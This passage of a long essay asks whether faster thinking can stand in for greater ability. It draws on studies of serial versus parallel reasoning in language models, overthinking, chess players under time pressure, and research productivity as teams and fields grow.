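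The method did worse on programming, where there was no good way to choose among the answers. On mathematics, the long chain was also better when each method had only one try and a budget of about 3,500 tokens.

Comparing the two approaches at equal delay favors parallel thinking, because the many short answers can use far more thinking in total. On the olympiad problems, a model running 9× faster could finish its full reasoning in the time that the short answers took, and it would do about as well as many short answers produced in parallel.

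The method of choosing among several answers can alone determine whether extra attempts raise or lower accuracy. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models write three programs for each of 100 problems. When the same model judged which program to submit, accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower than with a single attempt, mostly because the judging stage often failed to return a usable choice. When the researchers instead chose among the same programs by running them on the examples supplied with each problem, accuracy was 6.8 points higher than with a single attempt.

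Outside mathematics and programming, *UniT* (2026) reports an advantage for serial thinking in image generation. On one test, a sequence of four images, each refining the last, did as well as the best of ten separate images.

| Study | Task | Serial against parallel | Held equal | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Routes through a graph | One longer search against the best of several shorter ones | Total tokens | Serial |
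| Aggarwal and Welleck | Competition mathematics | One longer chain against a majority vote | Total tokens | Serial, almost always |
| Zeng and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Repeated revision against fresh attempts, with credit for any correct answer | Total tokens | Parallel |
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics and formal proofs | Full-length reasoning against many immediate solutions | Delay | Parallel, mostly |
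| *UniT* | Image generation | Refining one image against the best of several | Number of images | Serial |

These results are compatible. Parallel thinking works well when a short chain already has a fair chance of success and there is a reliable way to pick out the right answer. Ten attempts will include a success 89 per cent of the time if a short chain succeeds one time in five, but almost never if it succeeds one time in a million. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes how, once a model has solved the easy problems, each additional problem often takes exponentially more parallel attempts, so progress levels off at any practical budget.

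A fast mind can also imitate a group of isolated slow minds by making separate attempts one after another, or it can put all its time into a single long chain of steps, which the group can't do. With the same total amount of thinking, the fast mind should therefore do at least as well as the group, as long as it chooses sensibly between the two approaches.

### When longer thinking stops helping

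Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) finds the earliest point at which a reasoning chain's accuracy peaks, then measures how many tokens follow and how much accuracy is lost. Extra tokens waste time, but if they also reduce accuracy, faster thinking could make ideas worse unless the thinker knows when to stop.

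*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports diminishing returns from longer reasoning in two open models, which sometimes abandoned correct answers. In *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), Caldarella, Talon and colleagues worked mainly with models that reason about images and diagrams, and made each model give an answer after every line of its reasoning. Accuracy would have been nearly ten percentage points higher on average if the models had stopped at their first correct answer. The later errors were mostly faulty logic and misreadings of the image, and few were arithmetic mistakes.

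But only someone who already knew the answer could stop a model at that point. A model that answers after each of 30 lines will also sometimes be right by luck, and this method counts those lucky guesses as correct answers that the model later lost. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost correct answers more often on open-ended questions (24 per cent) than on multiple-choice questions (11 per cent), where lucky guesses are easier. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the comparison doesn't show how many of the lost answers a realistic stopping rule could recover.

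Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured the loss more directly and found it much smaller. They took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer to a mathematics problem, chosen without regard to how its chain had ended, and had the model continue from each point four times. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. The model kept its correct answer all four times at 348 of the 379 points, and most of the losses came from a few problems. Even a perfect stopping rule would have raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

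Zhou and colleagues also explain why other researchers have seen accuracy fall as chains grow longer. Models tend to finish easy problems early, so the chains still running after thousands of tokens are mostly working on hard ones. Their accuracy can be low even if no answer has got worse. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points between about 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The chains that kept going improved by 20.0 points, but the loss of the easy problems lowered the average by 24.4.

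Another test interrupted correct reasoning with a false correction, which claimed there was an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right 32 per cent of the time when it had to answer immediately and 94 per cent when it could keep thinking, almost the same as without the interruption. For this model, more thinking repaired mistakes much more often than it caused them.

Parallel thinking can be wasteful or harmful too. In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked for the number of attempts that gave a model its best overall score on a test. In 78 of the 84 combinations they tried, the average problem needed less than half that number. On some problems, accuracy fell towards zero as the number of votes rose. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, adding votes makes the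 wrong answer more likely to win.

Most of this evidence comes from small, open models. Measuring overthinking this way requires interrupting a chain of thought and forcing an answer, which Ma and colleagues say they couldn't do with closed models. The closest evidence on frontier models, the most capable ones available, is an earlier study by Kapoor and colleagues of models working as agents, which carry out tasks over many actions. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and test. That count combines cases where extra thinking made no difference with cases where it reduced accuracy, so the study is weak evidence that thinking longer makes strong models worse.

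Yang and colleagues did find that pausing to review hurt the performance of a recent low-cost model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It completed 78 of 160 office-style tasks in simulated apps when it worked straight through, but only 55 when it stopped to review its progress every two turns. They ran the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 only with a single answer per task, so their results don't show whether pausing would have hurt its performance too.

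Some evidence suggests that overthinking becomes less of a problem as models improve. Zeng and colleagues found that wrong answers came with longer chains than right ones in every model they tried, but the gap was smaller in the stronger models. In the newest model Zhou and colleagues tested, 1.9 per cent of chains reached a correct answer early and then lost it, compared with 3.4 per cent in their main 1.5-billion-parameter model. Neither comparison included a frontier model.

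### Which intellectual work looks like a long chain

The clearest examples of serial problems come from computing and physics. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* lists cellular automata, physical systems, sequences of decisions and questions that need several steps of reasoning. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at each tick according to their neighbours' states. For some automata, the only known way to find the state after a million ticks is to work through all million. P-complete problems are the best candidates for being serial, because a fast parallel method for any one of them would yield one for every problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. Most experts think that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

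Building a theory in which each concept rests on earlier ones seems to involve a long chain of dependent steps, as does planning many moves ahead in a game. Looking for a counterexample, naming a product or screening a list of chemicals looks more like many short, separate chains. Most research seems to mix the two. A mathematician may try twenty unrelated approaches, then spend months following the one that works.

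Some problems, however, only seem to need a long chain of steps. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, each of which needs the previous total. But the numbers also form 500 pairs that each add up to 1,001, so one multiplication gives the answer, 500,500. A research problem that seems to need decades of patient steps may have a similar shortcut, and finding it may depend more on ability, or on a lucky attempt, than on speed.

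A finished proof is a poor guide to how much of the work behind it had to be done in order. Its steps follow one another on the page, but the mathematician may have found the middle first, and a hundred people could each check a different step at the same time. Even when each step does depend on the one before, some steps may be experiments, which faster thinking can't speed up, and every additional step is another chance to make a mistake.

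The share of a project's thinking that has to happen in sequence limits how much a larger team can speed it up. Under Amdahl's law, if that share is 5 per cent, a large enough team can finish up to 20 times as fast. If it is half, no team can finish even twice as fast, and any further speedup requires faster thinking or a better method. No one seems to have measured this share for any field of research.

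## Whether speed can stand in for ability

A better method can avoid a long chain of steps that no team could shorten. If enough extra speed could always make up for lacking that method, a cleverer mind would just be a faster one. The argument for this view starts from what computers are.

### A clerk with enough paper

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) explains the digital computer by comparing it to a human clerk who works from a book of fixed rules, has no authority to depart from them, and has an unlimited supply of paper. A digital computer can do whatever such a clerk could do. Conversely, a patient clerk can carry out any computer program line by line. If a superior mind is a physical process that a computer could simulate, a clerk with the right book could eventually produce all its answers, and a fast enough clerk could produce them within days.

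The discussion under *Superintelligence 5* covered the argument, mentioned in a note in Bostrom's book, that if people can already solve every problem a computer can, a quality superintelligence seems to be "just radically faster than a human at these problems".

The physicist David Deutsch defends a version of the view that speed can stand in for ability. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that only speed and memory limit the programs a brain can run, and that people can add both, using whatever technology a rival mind uses. In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if brains lack speed or memory, computers can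 make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He thinks that saying brains fall short in some other way amounts to claiming that the world can't be explained, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

Deutsch thinks speed isn't enough without the right program, which he believes people have and apes don't. Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence. He doubted that these adults could invent a quantum algorithm. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, they lack knowledge and a reason to acquire it, much as an English speaker may never bother to learn Mandarin. Patel then brought up identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, and Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of their upbringing might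 explain it.

That explanation is unconvincing, but even if Deutsch is right, people who lack the knowledge won't get it just by thinking faster. They have to learn it, often from somebody else. His argument better supports the claim that people have the same potential than the claim that speed and ability are the same thing.

Someone also has to write the clerk's rule book. One participant in the reading group imagined giving a monkey an extremely fast universal computer. The monkey would know what it wanted, such as unlimited bananas, but not how to program the computer to get it. The participant thought a human owner would do better but would still be limited by human ability in choosing a method.

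A defender of speed might argue that a fast mind could prove a theorem without choosing what to try. It could write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check mechanically whether each is a valid proof. This requires no insight, and it finds a proof if there is one. But with an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10^1,477 strings of 1,000 characters. In the same time, a mind a million times faster could search strings only about four characters longer. Deutsch himself accepts that solving some problems would take longer than the universe will last, and gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

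Occasional mistakes matter less than they seem to, because a fast mind has time to repeat each step. If the clerk gets one step in twenty wrong, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is only 0.6 per cent. One member of the reading group, who had acted out a simple computer by hand in a class, thought that even a massive team would struggle. Another replied that the clerk could arrange the calculation to tolerate errors. If the errors are independent, doing each step 21 times and keeping the majority answer cuts the error rate from one in twenty to about one in a billion. But repetition helps only when the clerk usually gets the step right. It would not help a mathematician who is wrong about which problem matters, because he would make the same mistake each time.

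Several commenters on Deutsch's book objected that computing an answer is different from understanding it. One pointed out that a young child could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing what they were for, and might later forget how without noticing. This hardly matters if people only want the answer, because a proof is just as valid when the person carrying out its steps doesn't understand it. But it matters a great deal when that person has to come up with the next idea, because copying out a thousand pages of someone else's reasoning without following it leaves them no better able to write the next page themselves.

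### Sudden jumps

Another commenter in the reading group noted that gradually speeding up a mind gradually shortens every task, whereas gradually improving its methods can leave a task infeasible for years and then suddenly make it feasible. This difference makes it easier to tell speed from ability.

The commenter's example was the problem of dividing a graph's points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between them, and getting within 15 per cent of the best possible division. Until the mid-1990s, the best fast method guaranteed only about half of the maximum, so anyone who needed a guaranteed 85 per cent had to do something close to an exhaustive search. Goemans and Williamson then found a fast method that guarantees about 88 per cent. The guarantee rose by less than a factor of two, but the time needed to guarantee 85 per cent fell drastically.

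The travelling salesman problem shows how much a better method can reduce the work. There are about 3 × 10^23 round trips through 25 cities, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would take about ten million years. A thousandfold speed-up would reduce that to ten thousand years. A method from the early 1960s records the best way to cover each subset of the cities, so it never works out the same stretch twice. It needs about 20 billion steps, which the original computer could do in about 20 seconds.

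A commenter in the thread replied that the distinction between speed and ability is blurry. A search method that takes n log n steps instead of n² is about 50,000 times faster on a million items. A designer who used it to search through possible designs would seem to have become cleverer, even though the gain looks like one of speed. Speed can also improve quality directly, for example by letting researchers run more trials, which reduces the error in an experiment.

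On a single task with a deadline, an observer may be unable to tell whether a mind has become faster or better. It is easier to tell across several tasks, because a speed-up divides the thinking time for all of them by the same number, while the 25-city method does not help with writing a sonnet.

### What Vinge's dog assumes

Turing's argument doesn't cover Vinge's dog, because a dog can't follow a rule book, however much time and paper it has. The example therefore shows that speed isn't enough for some minds, but it leaves open whether speed is enough for a mind that can follow written instructions, as a human's can.

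It also assumes that a dog can have only a limited number of thoughts, and that speed would only make it run out of them sooner. This is untested, since no one has kept a dog's mind going for a thousand years.

Deutsch and Patel disagreed about whether cats are creative. Patel described a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping onto the handle, having never seen another animal do it. He thought the cat seemed to be forming a theory and testing it, which would be a limited form of creativity. Deutsch thought the cat's genes supplied a very sophisticated program for dealing with unfamiliar surroundings, and that another animal with the same program would do the same thing in the same situation. If Deutsch is right, a thousand years would give a dog more situations to deal with but no new way of thinking about them. But if creativity comes in degrees, as Patel's view implies,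 it is less clear that a thousand years of slight creativity would produce nothing new.

A human might not do very well under the dog's conditions either. Someone who grew up without language, teachers or books would start with almost none of earlier people's discoveries. Bostrom argued that human achievements owe more to the design of the brain than to membership of a large society, and pointed to the skills of isolated bands of hunter-gatherers. But *Superintelligence 5* notes that even those bands inherit the knowledge of many earlier generations. Some of the apparent difference in ability between dogs and people may be a difference in what each can pass on.

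A sped-up dog would be a less hopeless case if only a small change stood between it and an accumulating culture. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* discusses whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and treats a "yes" as a reason to expect sudden jumps in machine ability too. Deutsch thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind without extra hardware, although someone would have to make intricate changes to its neurons. Vinge similarly said that the result might differ if the dog were rewired first. In all these cases, rewiring provides an ability that speed couldn't, and speed becomes valuable afterwards.

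Vinge also thought a sped-up human mind like his prisoner's would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". But three weeks at his millionfold speed-up is about 57,000 years of thought, which would give the prisoner plenty of time to escape before burning out.

Two mathematicians can both read, follow a proof and learn a new technique, so the difference between them may be nothing like the difference between a dog and a person. The weaker one might get a long way with more time. The best measurements of how far extra time takes people come from chess.

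### Grandmasters in a hurry

Chess ratings measure players' ability on a single scale, usually Elo, and organisers vary how long players have to think. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent of the points in a long match, and one rated 400 above should score about 91 per cent.

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that world-class chess players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts, but focused on the promising ones much earlier. Gobet recounts in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* de Groot's remark that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long. Taken literally, this means that a 180-fold speed-up would not have given the amateur Euwe's level of understanding, though the remark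 is de Groot's judgement, not a measured rate.

Chabris and Hearst later compared top grandmasters' rapid games, at less than 30 seconds a move, with classical games between the same players, at about three minutes a move. A computer flagged every blunder, generally a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the computer's own choice. The players made 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in the rapid games and 5.02 in the classical ones. For games of 49 moves, that is roughly one blunder per player every three rapid games and every four classical games. Chabris and Hearst called the difference substantial and took it as evidence that looking ahead, which takes time, matters more in expert chess than earlier researchers had claimed.

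Gobet thought the same figures showed only a small loss. The players had about a sixth of the time but made only 36.5 per cent more blunders, or fewer than two extra per 1,000 moves. He argued that if chess skill depended mainly on search, losing so much time should have made their play worse than it did. In his view, experts rely on recognising familiar patterns, which bring good moves to mind almost at once. In a computer model he built, a player with 150,000 stored patterns, roughly as many as a grandmaster has, gets 85 per cent of its candidate moves from patterns and the rest from general rules.

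The blunder count can't settle this argument because, as Gobet points out, it includes only gross mistakes, while top players more often lose through an accumulation of small ones, and nobody had counted weaker players' blunders for comparison. But his inference is also shaky. Even an efficient chess program must examine about six times as many positions to look one half-move further ahead. A player who depended entirely on search might therefore lose only one half-move of depth from a sixfold cut in time, which could easily be a small loss too.

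Later grandmasters made fewer blunders in rapid games. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, reanalysed the rapid games from 1993 to 1998 with a stronger program, which found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves. In the same tournament between 2002 and 2007, the rate was 5.84. The researchers suggest that players had adapted after the World Chess Federation shortened most tournament games in 2000. The later players also had higher ratings, though the researchers attribute that to a general rise in ratings. If Chabris and Hearst's figures are a guide to the effect of thinking time, the later players improved, without extra time, by about as much as they would have with three and a half times as long to think.

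Garry Kasparov's simultaneous matches give a rough estimate of how many rating points a player loses with less time to think. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) reported that he played only slightly below his usual strength against about six grandmasters at once. Gobet gives his median performance rating in such matches as 2682. If his normal rating was about 2750 and he had a sixth of the usual time for each game, he lost about 70 points. A sixth of the time is about 2.6 halvings, so he lost about 26 points per halving. His results varied so much from match to match that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

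Researchers can also study hurried play by checking whether the same people win. According to *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), results in blitz chess, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' overall ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9. The best slow players are therefore usually the best fast players, but they may still play much worse when hurried. If every player became 300 points weaker in blitz, the correlation would be just as high. The correlation also doesn't show that blitz players rely on recognition alone. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) argues that they look ahead too.

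Chess players choose worse moves when they have very little time. Patrick Burns (2025), in *Expert Intuition under Time Pressure*, compared 200 games from a 2023 championship in which players had one minute for the whole game, about 1.2 seconds a move, with 200 games from that year's world championship in 15-minute chess. The moves in the longer games were significantly closer to a strong chess program's choices. The two events had different fields of players, which may explain some of the gap.

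Some positions are also harder than others. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes a study of more than 25 million games, limited to endings with so few pieces that computers know every correct move. Players made more errors when a larger share of the available moves were mistakes, and this share predicted errors better than the players' skill or the time they had left.

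### What a doubling buys a chess program

Chess programs allow a cleaner test, since a tester can double the thinking time and change nothing else. In 2016, Andreas Strangmüller, a computer-chess enthusiast, played the program Komodo against a copy of itself that had twice as long to think. At the fastest setting, the extra time gave the copy an advantage of about 140 rating points. He kept doubling the time for both sides, and by the eighth doubling the advantage had fallen to about 50 points. Part of the decline comes from draws, which become more common as play gets stronger and reduce the measured gap between the two sides.

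Suppose a weaker program of this kind is 400 points behind a rival, and each doubling adds 87 per cent as many points as the one before, which roughly fits those two results. Starting from the fastest setting, the first four doublings add 140, 122, 106 and 92 points, or 460 in total, so a 16× speed-up more than closes the gap.

If the weaker program has already had its eight doublings, the next adds only 46 points, and the one after that 40. If gains keep shrinking at this rate, endless doublings would add only about 350 points in total. No speed-up could then close the same 400-point gap, and the program would need better chess knowledge. Another curve that fits the two results might have no ceiling, but the last few points would still require enormous speed-ups.

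At Kasparov's rate of 26 points per doubling, a human player would need about 15 doublings to close a 400-point gap, a speed-up of more than 30,000 times, even if the rate never declined. The 50× speed-up that multiplied the mathematician's attempts would add about 150 points. That is enough for a player to score 70 per cent against themselves at normal speed, but not enough to bring a strong amateur up to Euwe's level.

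How far speed can make up for lower ability also depends on the player. Before programs could beat the best humans, followers of computer chess generally thought that machines did best in fast games and that strong humans gained more from long ones, because people concentrated on a few important lines and followed them deeper. Better judgement about where to look makes each extra minute more useful, so ability and speed often multiply each other's effects.

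### Weak models with more attempts

Researchers can make the same comparison outside chess with language models. They can give a weak model hundreds of attempts at a problem and a strong model only one, then see which does better.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on real software faults. An open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with a single attempt at each. Automatic tests checked the repairs, so the model didn't have to pick out the ones that worked.

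The model never fixed 44 per cent of the faults, even with 250 attempts at each. If every attempt had had a 15.9 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts per fault would have fixed 97 per cent of them. But the model had a good chance on some faults and almost none on others. An average success rate can therefore make extra attempts look far more effective than they are.

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that the answer depends on the test. They gave a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama a budget of 512 attempts and used a separate model to grade its reasoning. On 500 competition problems, it scored 72.2 per cent, slightly ahead of the 71.4 per cent scored by a 405-billion-parameter Llama with one attempt. On a harder competition, the small model scored 10.0 per cent and the large one 23.3 per cent. A three-billion-parameter version with the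 same kind of help beat the large model on both tests, scoring 75.6 and 30.0 per cent.

The harder competition had only 30 problems, so these scores represent three, seven and nine correct answers. The grader also added ability that a lone fast thinker wouldn't have. Even so, the results fit the pattern from the software repairs. More attempts let the billion-parameter model make up for its small size on problems it sometimes solved, but mostly not on the rest. On the hard problems, increasing the model from one billion parameters to three helped more than hundreds of attempts had.

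Size is only a rough measure of ability, because training matters as well. The small model that Aggarwal and Welleck trained to think to a set length did better at mathematics than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o when both used the same number of tokens. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' graph experiment, the models trained on whole searches learned to turn back. The models trained only on perfect routes would have needed nearly two thousand attempts to come close to what the others did in one, so extra speed would have been an inefficient way to make up for the difference in training.

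Extra thinking may help least when the error comes before the reasoning starts. If a model miscounts the objects in a picture, it can reason for longer and still be using the wrong number. More time helps only if the model looks again and sees something different.

Developers often make a language model faster by making it smaller, which usually makes its answers worse. The model passes each token through its layers one after another, so a network with fewer layers responds sooner. GPT-3.5 was quicker than GPT-4 for this kind of reason. All these comparisons leave out that tradeoff. A forecaster who combines the small model's speed with the large model's ability is describing a system that nobody has built.

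Whether a small, fast model is worth using depends on how much less able it is than a large one. Suppose the large model solves a problem on 40 per cent of its attempts, and the small one runs five times as fast. If the small model succeeds on 10 per cent of its attempts, it has a 41 per cent chance of solving the problem in the time the large model takes for one attempt, so the two are about equal if something can check the answers. If it succeeds on only 1 per cent, its chance is 5 per cent, and it would have to run about 50 times as fast as the large model to match it.

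## What many contributors and few contributors show

Nobody has ever sped up a scientist's thinking, but governments and companies have hired many more scientists, and forecasters often use the results to guess what faster minds would achieve. This works only if fifty people have much the same effect as one person thinking fifty times as fast.

### One fast mind against a group

In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace listed three disadvantages of a group compared with a sped-up mind. The group's task has to divide into parts that people can work on at the same time, its members usually spend more effort on communication, and it can't finish any single piece of work as fast. Ten people looking for the same fact on the internet, for example, would find it only a little sooner than one person. She concluded that a comparable fast mind should do at least as well as a group at anything.

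A fast mind could do the work of a group by switching rapidly between tasks, as a computer does to run several programs at once. At 50× speed, it could do an hour's work on one person's part of a project in 72 seconds, then move to the next part, and finish an hour's work on all fifty parts in an hour of clock time. But fifty people can't match the fast mind's speed when the steps depend on one another.

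Suppose a project needs W hours of thinking in total, and its longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before takes D hours. A group of k people needs at least W/k hours or D hours, whichever is longer. One mind running k times as fast needs W/k hours. If W is 1,000 and D is 100, fifty people need at least 100 hours, and one mind running fifty times as fast needs 20. If D is 10, both could finish in 20 hours, not counting the time the group spends talking.

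Grace noticed one exception, that a group's members may have different knowledge and approaches. She didn't count this as an advantage of groups in general, since a single fast system could also take different approaches at different times. If each of fifty specialities takes five years to learn, a mind running at 50× speed could learn them all in five years of clock time, the same time fifty students would need to learn one each. That assumes the mind can remember all fifty and that none requires laboratory practice, which doesn't speed up. Someone's habits of thought, such as which problems they find interesting, may also be harder to acquire than their knowledge.

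Grace pointed out that groups such as companies, governments and academic fields also move slowly compared with the people in them. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react at once, but the company may have spent months or years working out how to have the right employee there.

If Grace is right, a fast mind could achieve at least as much by thinking as an equally knowledgeable group. It might also succeed where the group fails, because some of a group's failures come from having to work as a group. The brainstorming teams in Girotra and colleagues' experiment, for example, had fewer ideas than people who began alone. So when adding scientists brings disappointing results, we need to know whether working as a group caused them before we can tell what they imply about a fast mind.

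### Where the extra geniuses went

In the discussion under Grace's post, Phil Goetz argued that adding people to science has achieved almost nothing. Athens in the fourth century BC had perhaps a few hundred intellectuals, including Aristotle. The world may now have 1,000 or 10,000 times as many composers as in Mozart's day, but nobody recognises a thousand of them as Mozart's equals.

Goetz had also counted significant advances in science and technology, using four lists. From 1800 to 2000, the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000. The number of journals rose by about the same factor, and he guessed that the number of scientists did too. On these figures, the total number of recognised advances didn't depend on how many scientists there were.

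Goetz blamed the way science is organised: "Scientific activity can scale; recognition or propagation of it doesn't." Scientists in a field can read only so many papers a year between them, and they mostly read the ones that other scientists already cite, so the number of scientists whose work gets read grows much more slowly than the field. He thought the world might well have 10,000 composers better than Mozart without being able to recognise them.

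Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One asked how many times Goetz expected somebody to invent general relativity. Another had done one of the simple experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and said that each one after that was harder. The first experiment, which was worth a Nobel Prize, involved putting some graphene on a surface, attaching a few wires and taking measurements at low temperature. Some years later, a publishable experiment required making a sandwich of two graphene sheets and a layer of boron nitride, wiring it in exact positions and then destroying the surface underneath, without leaving a wrinkle.

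The same commenter pointed out that if the number of scientists made no difference, science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without slowing down, which seems very doubtful. Goetz answered that limited attention could explain both why fame has become rarer over time and why a few scientists have most of it at any moment, while the shortage of easy discoveries could explain only the first.

A more basic problem with Goetz's count of advances is that people who list great discoveries may well pick a similar number from each period, however much happened in it. The count for each period would then stay level even if real progress had grown a hundredfold. Goetz himself said that people tend to pick the most impressive achievement of each generation and call whoever did it an Einstein. His historical examples are also a biased sample, as another commenter noted, because he chose places already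 known for having had an Aristotle or a Newton.

### More researchers for the same growth

Economists have avoided the problem with lists by measuring the things that research is meant to improve. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) looked at computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the whole American economy. In most cases they defined research productivity as the yearly growth rate of what they were studying divided by the effective number of researchers. For the whole economy, they calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

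Research productivity fell almost everywhere. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year for nearly half a century, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. For medicine, the measure was years of life saved divided by the number of publications. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer, and by 2006 the figure was just over one. This measure rose until the mid-1980s, so discoveries in a field can get easier for a while before they get harder.

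Bloom and colleagues define an idea as an improvement of a certain percentage, so these figures don't show that researchers have fewer ideas than they used to. If a crop yield rises from 100 bushels an acre to 110 and then to 120, the gains are 10 per cent and 9.1 per cent. On this definition, research productivity has fallen even if the same number of people produced each gain. The economists acknowledge that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

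Their model of the decline is

growth rate of A = αA^(−β) × S,

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology improves. It follows that each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much total research effort as the doubling before. For chips, β is 0.2, so each doubling takes about 15 per cent more effort than the last. For the economy as a whole, β is 3.4 and each doubling takes more than ten times as much. Chip research has therefore been unusually rewarding, despite the 18-fold rise in staff.

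This model attributes the whole decline to harder problems because it assumes that twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress at any given level of technology. If researchers get in each other's way, part of the decline comes from crowding. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, the 23-fold rise in effort was equivalent to only a 4.8-fold rise, and research productivity fell by a factor of about 8.5 instead of 41. If the exponent is zero, which is Goetz's claim taken literally, the extra researchers added nothing and research productivity fell by a factor of less than two.

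The economy's record therefore fits almost any mixture of the two explanations, but they have very different consequences for a fast mind. It would find hard problems as hard as everyone else does, but it would avoid the crowding that occurs when many people work at once.

### When a field has too many papers

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for signs of the overcrowding that Goetz described. They used 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects to compare years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many.

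When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1 per cent received 8.6 per cent of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 per cent. The share going to the least cited half fell from 43.7 per cent to just over 20 per cent. Across all subjects, the ranking of the 50 most cited papers also changed much less from year to year in larger fields. The predicted correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one publishing 100,000.

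Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. First, overloaded readers fall back on familiar papers, and authors present their own work in terms of those papers to be understood. Second, new ideas compete and can keep one another from spreading, like avalanches on a sandpile. When sand falls slowly, one grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when it falls fast, many small avalanches interrupt one another before any gets far.

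The same citation pattern could arise if a field's best discoveries came early and deserved to remain the most cited. Chu and Evans can't rule out other causes, but they found that field size mattered even after accounting for the passage of time. Veteran scientists also cited the most famous papers more often when their field was publishing more, so newcomers learning a fixed list of classics can't fully explain the pattern.

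They also measured whether new papers displaced older work, using the disruption index. For any paper, F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. The index is

D = (F − B)/(F + B + R),

which runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it along with its references and two cite only the references, D is 0.4. A positive score suggests that the paper replaced what came before, and a negative one that it developed it.

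In fields with 1,000 papers a year, 8.8 per cent of new papers were among the most disruptive 5 per cent of all papers. The share was 3.6 per cent in fields with 10,000 papers and 0.6 per cent in fields with 100,000. Chu and Evans present this as evidence that growth can hold a field back. But multiplying the shares by the number of papers gives 88 highly disruptive papers a year in the small fields, 360 in the medium ones and 600 in the large ones. The large fields therefore produced about seven times as many highly disruptive papers as the small ones, which is a small increase for a hundred times as many papers, but well above the zero that Goetz suggested.

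A fast mind could keep up with its reading. At an hour per paper, an ordinary scientist would take fifty working years to read 100,000 papers, while a mind 50 times as fast would take one. It could also build on its own new ideas without first getting a whole field to notice them. But if other people had to notice its work, publishing fifty times as much would only add to the papers they already don't have time to read.

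### Small teams and large ones

Team size is a separate question from field size, since a field can be large even if everyone in it works alone. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Wu, Wang and Evans applied the disruption index to more than 50 million papers, patents and pieces of software. The version published in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers more than 65 million.

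Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Ten-person teams were 50 per cent more likely to write a highly cited paper, but they rarely wrote highly disruptive ones. Larger teams also built on newer and more popular work, and their papers attracted attention sooner.

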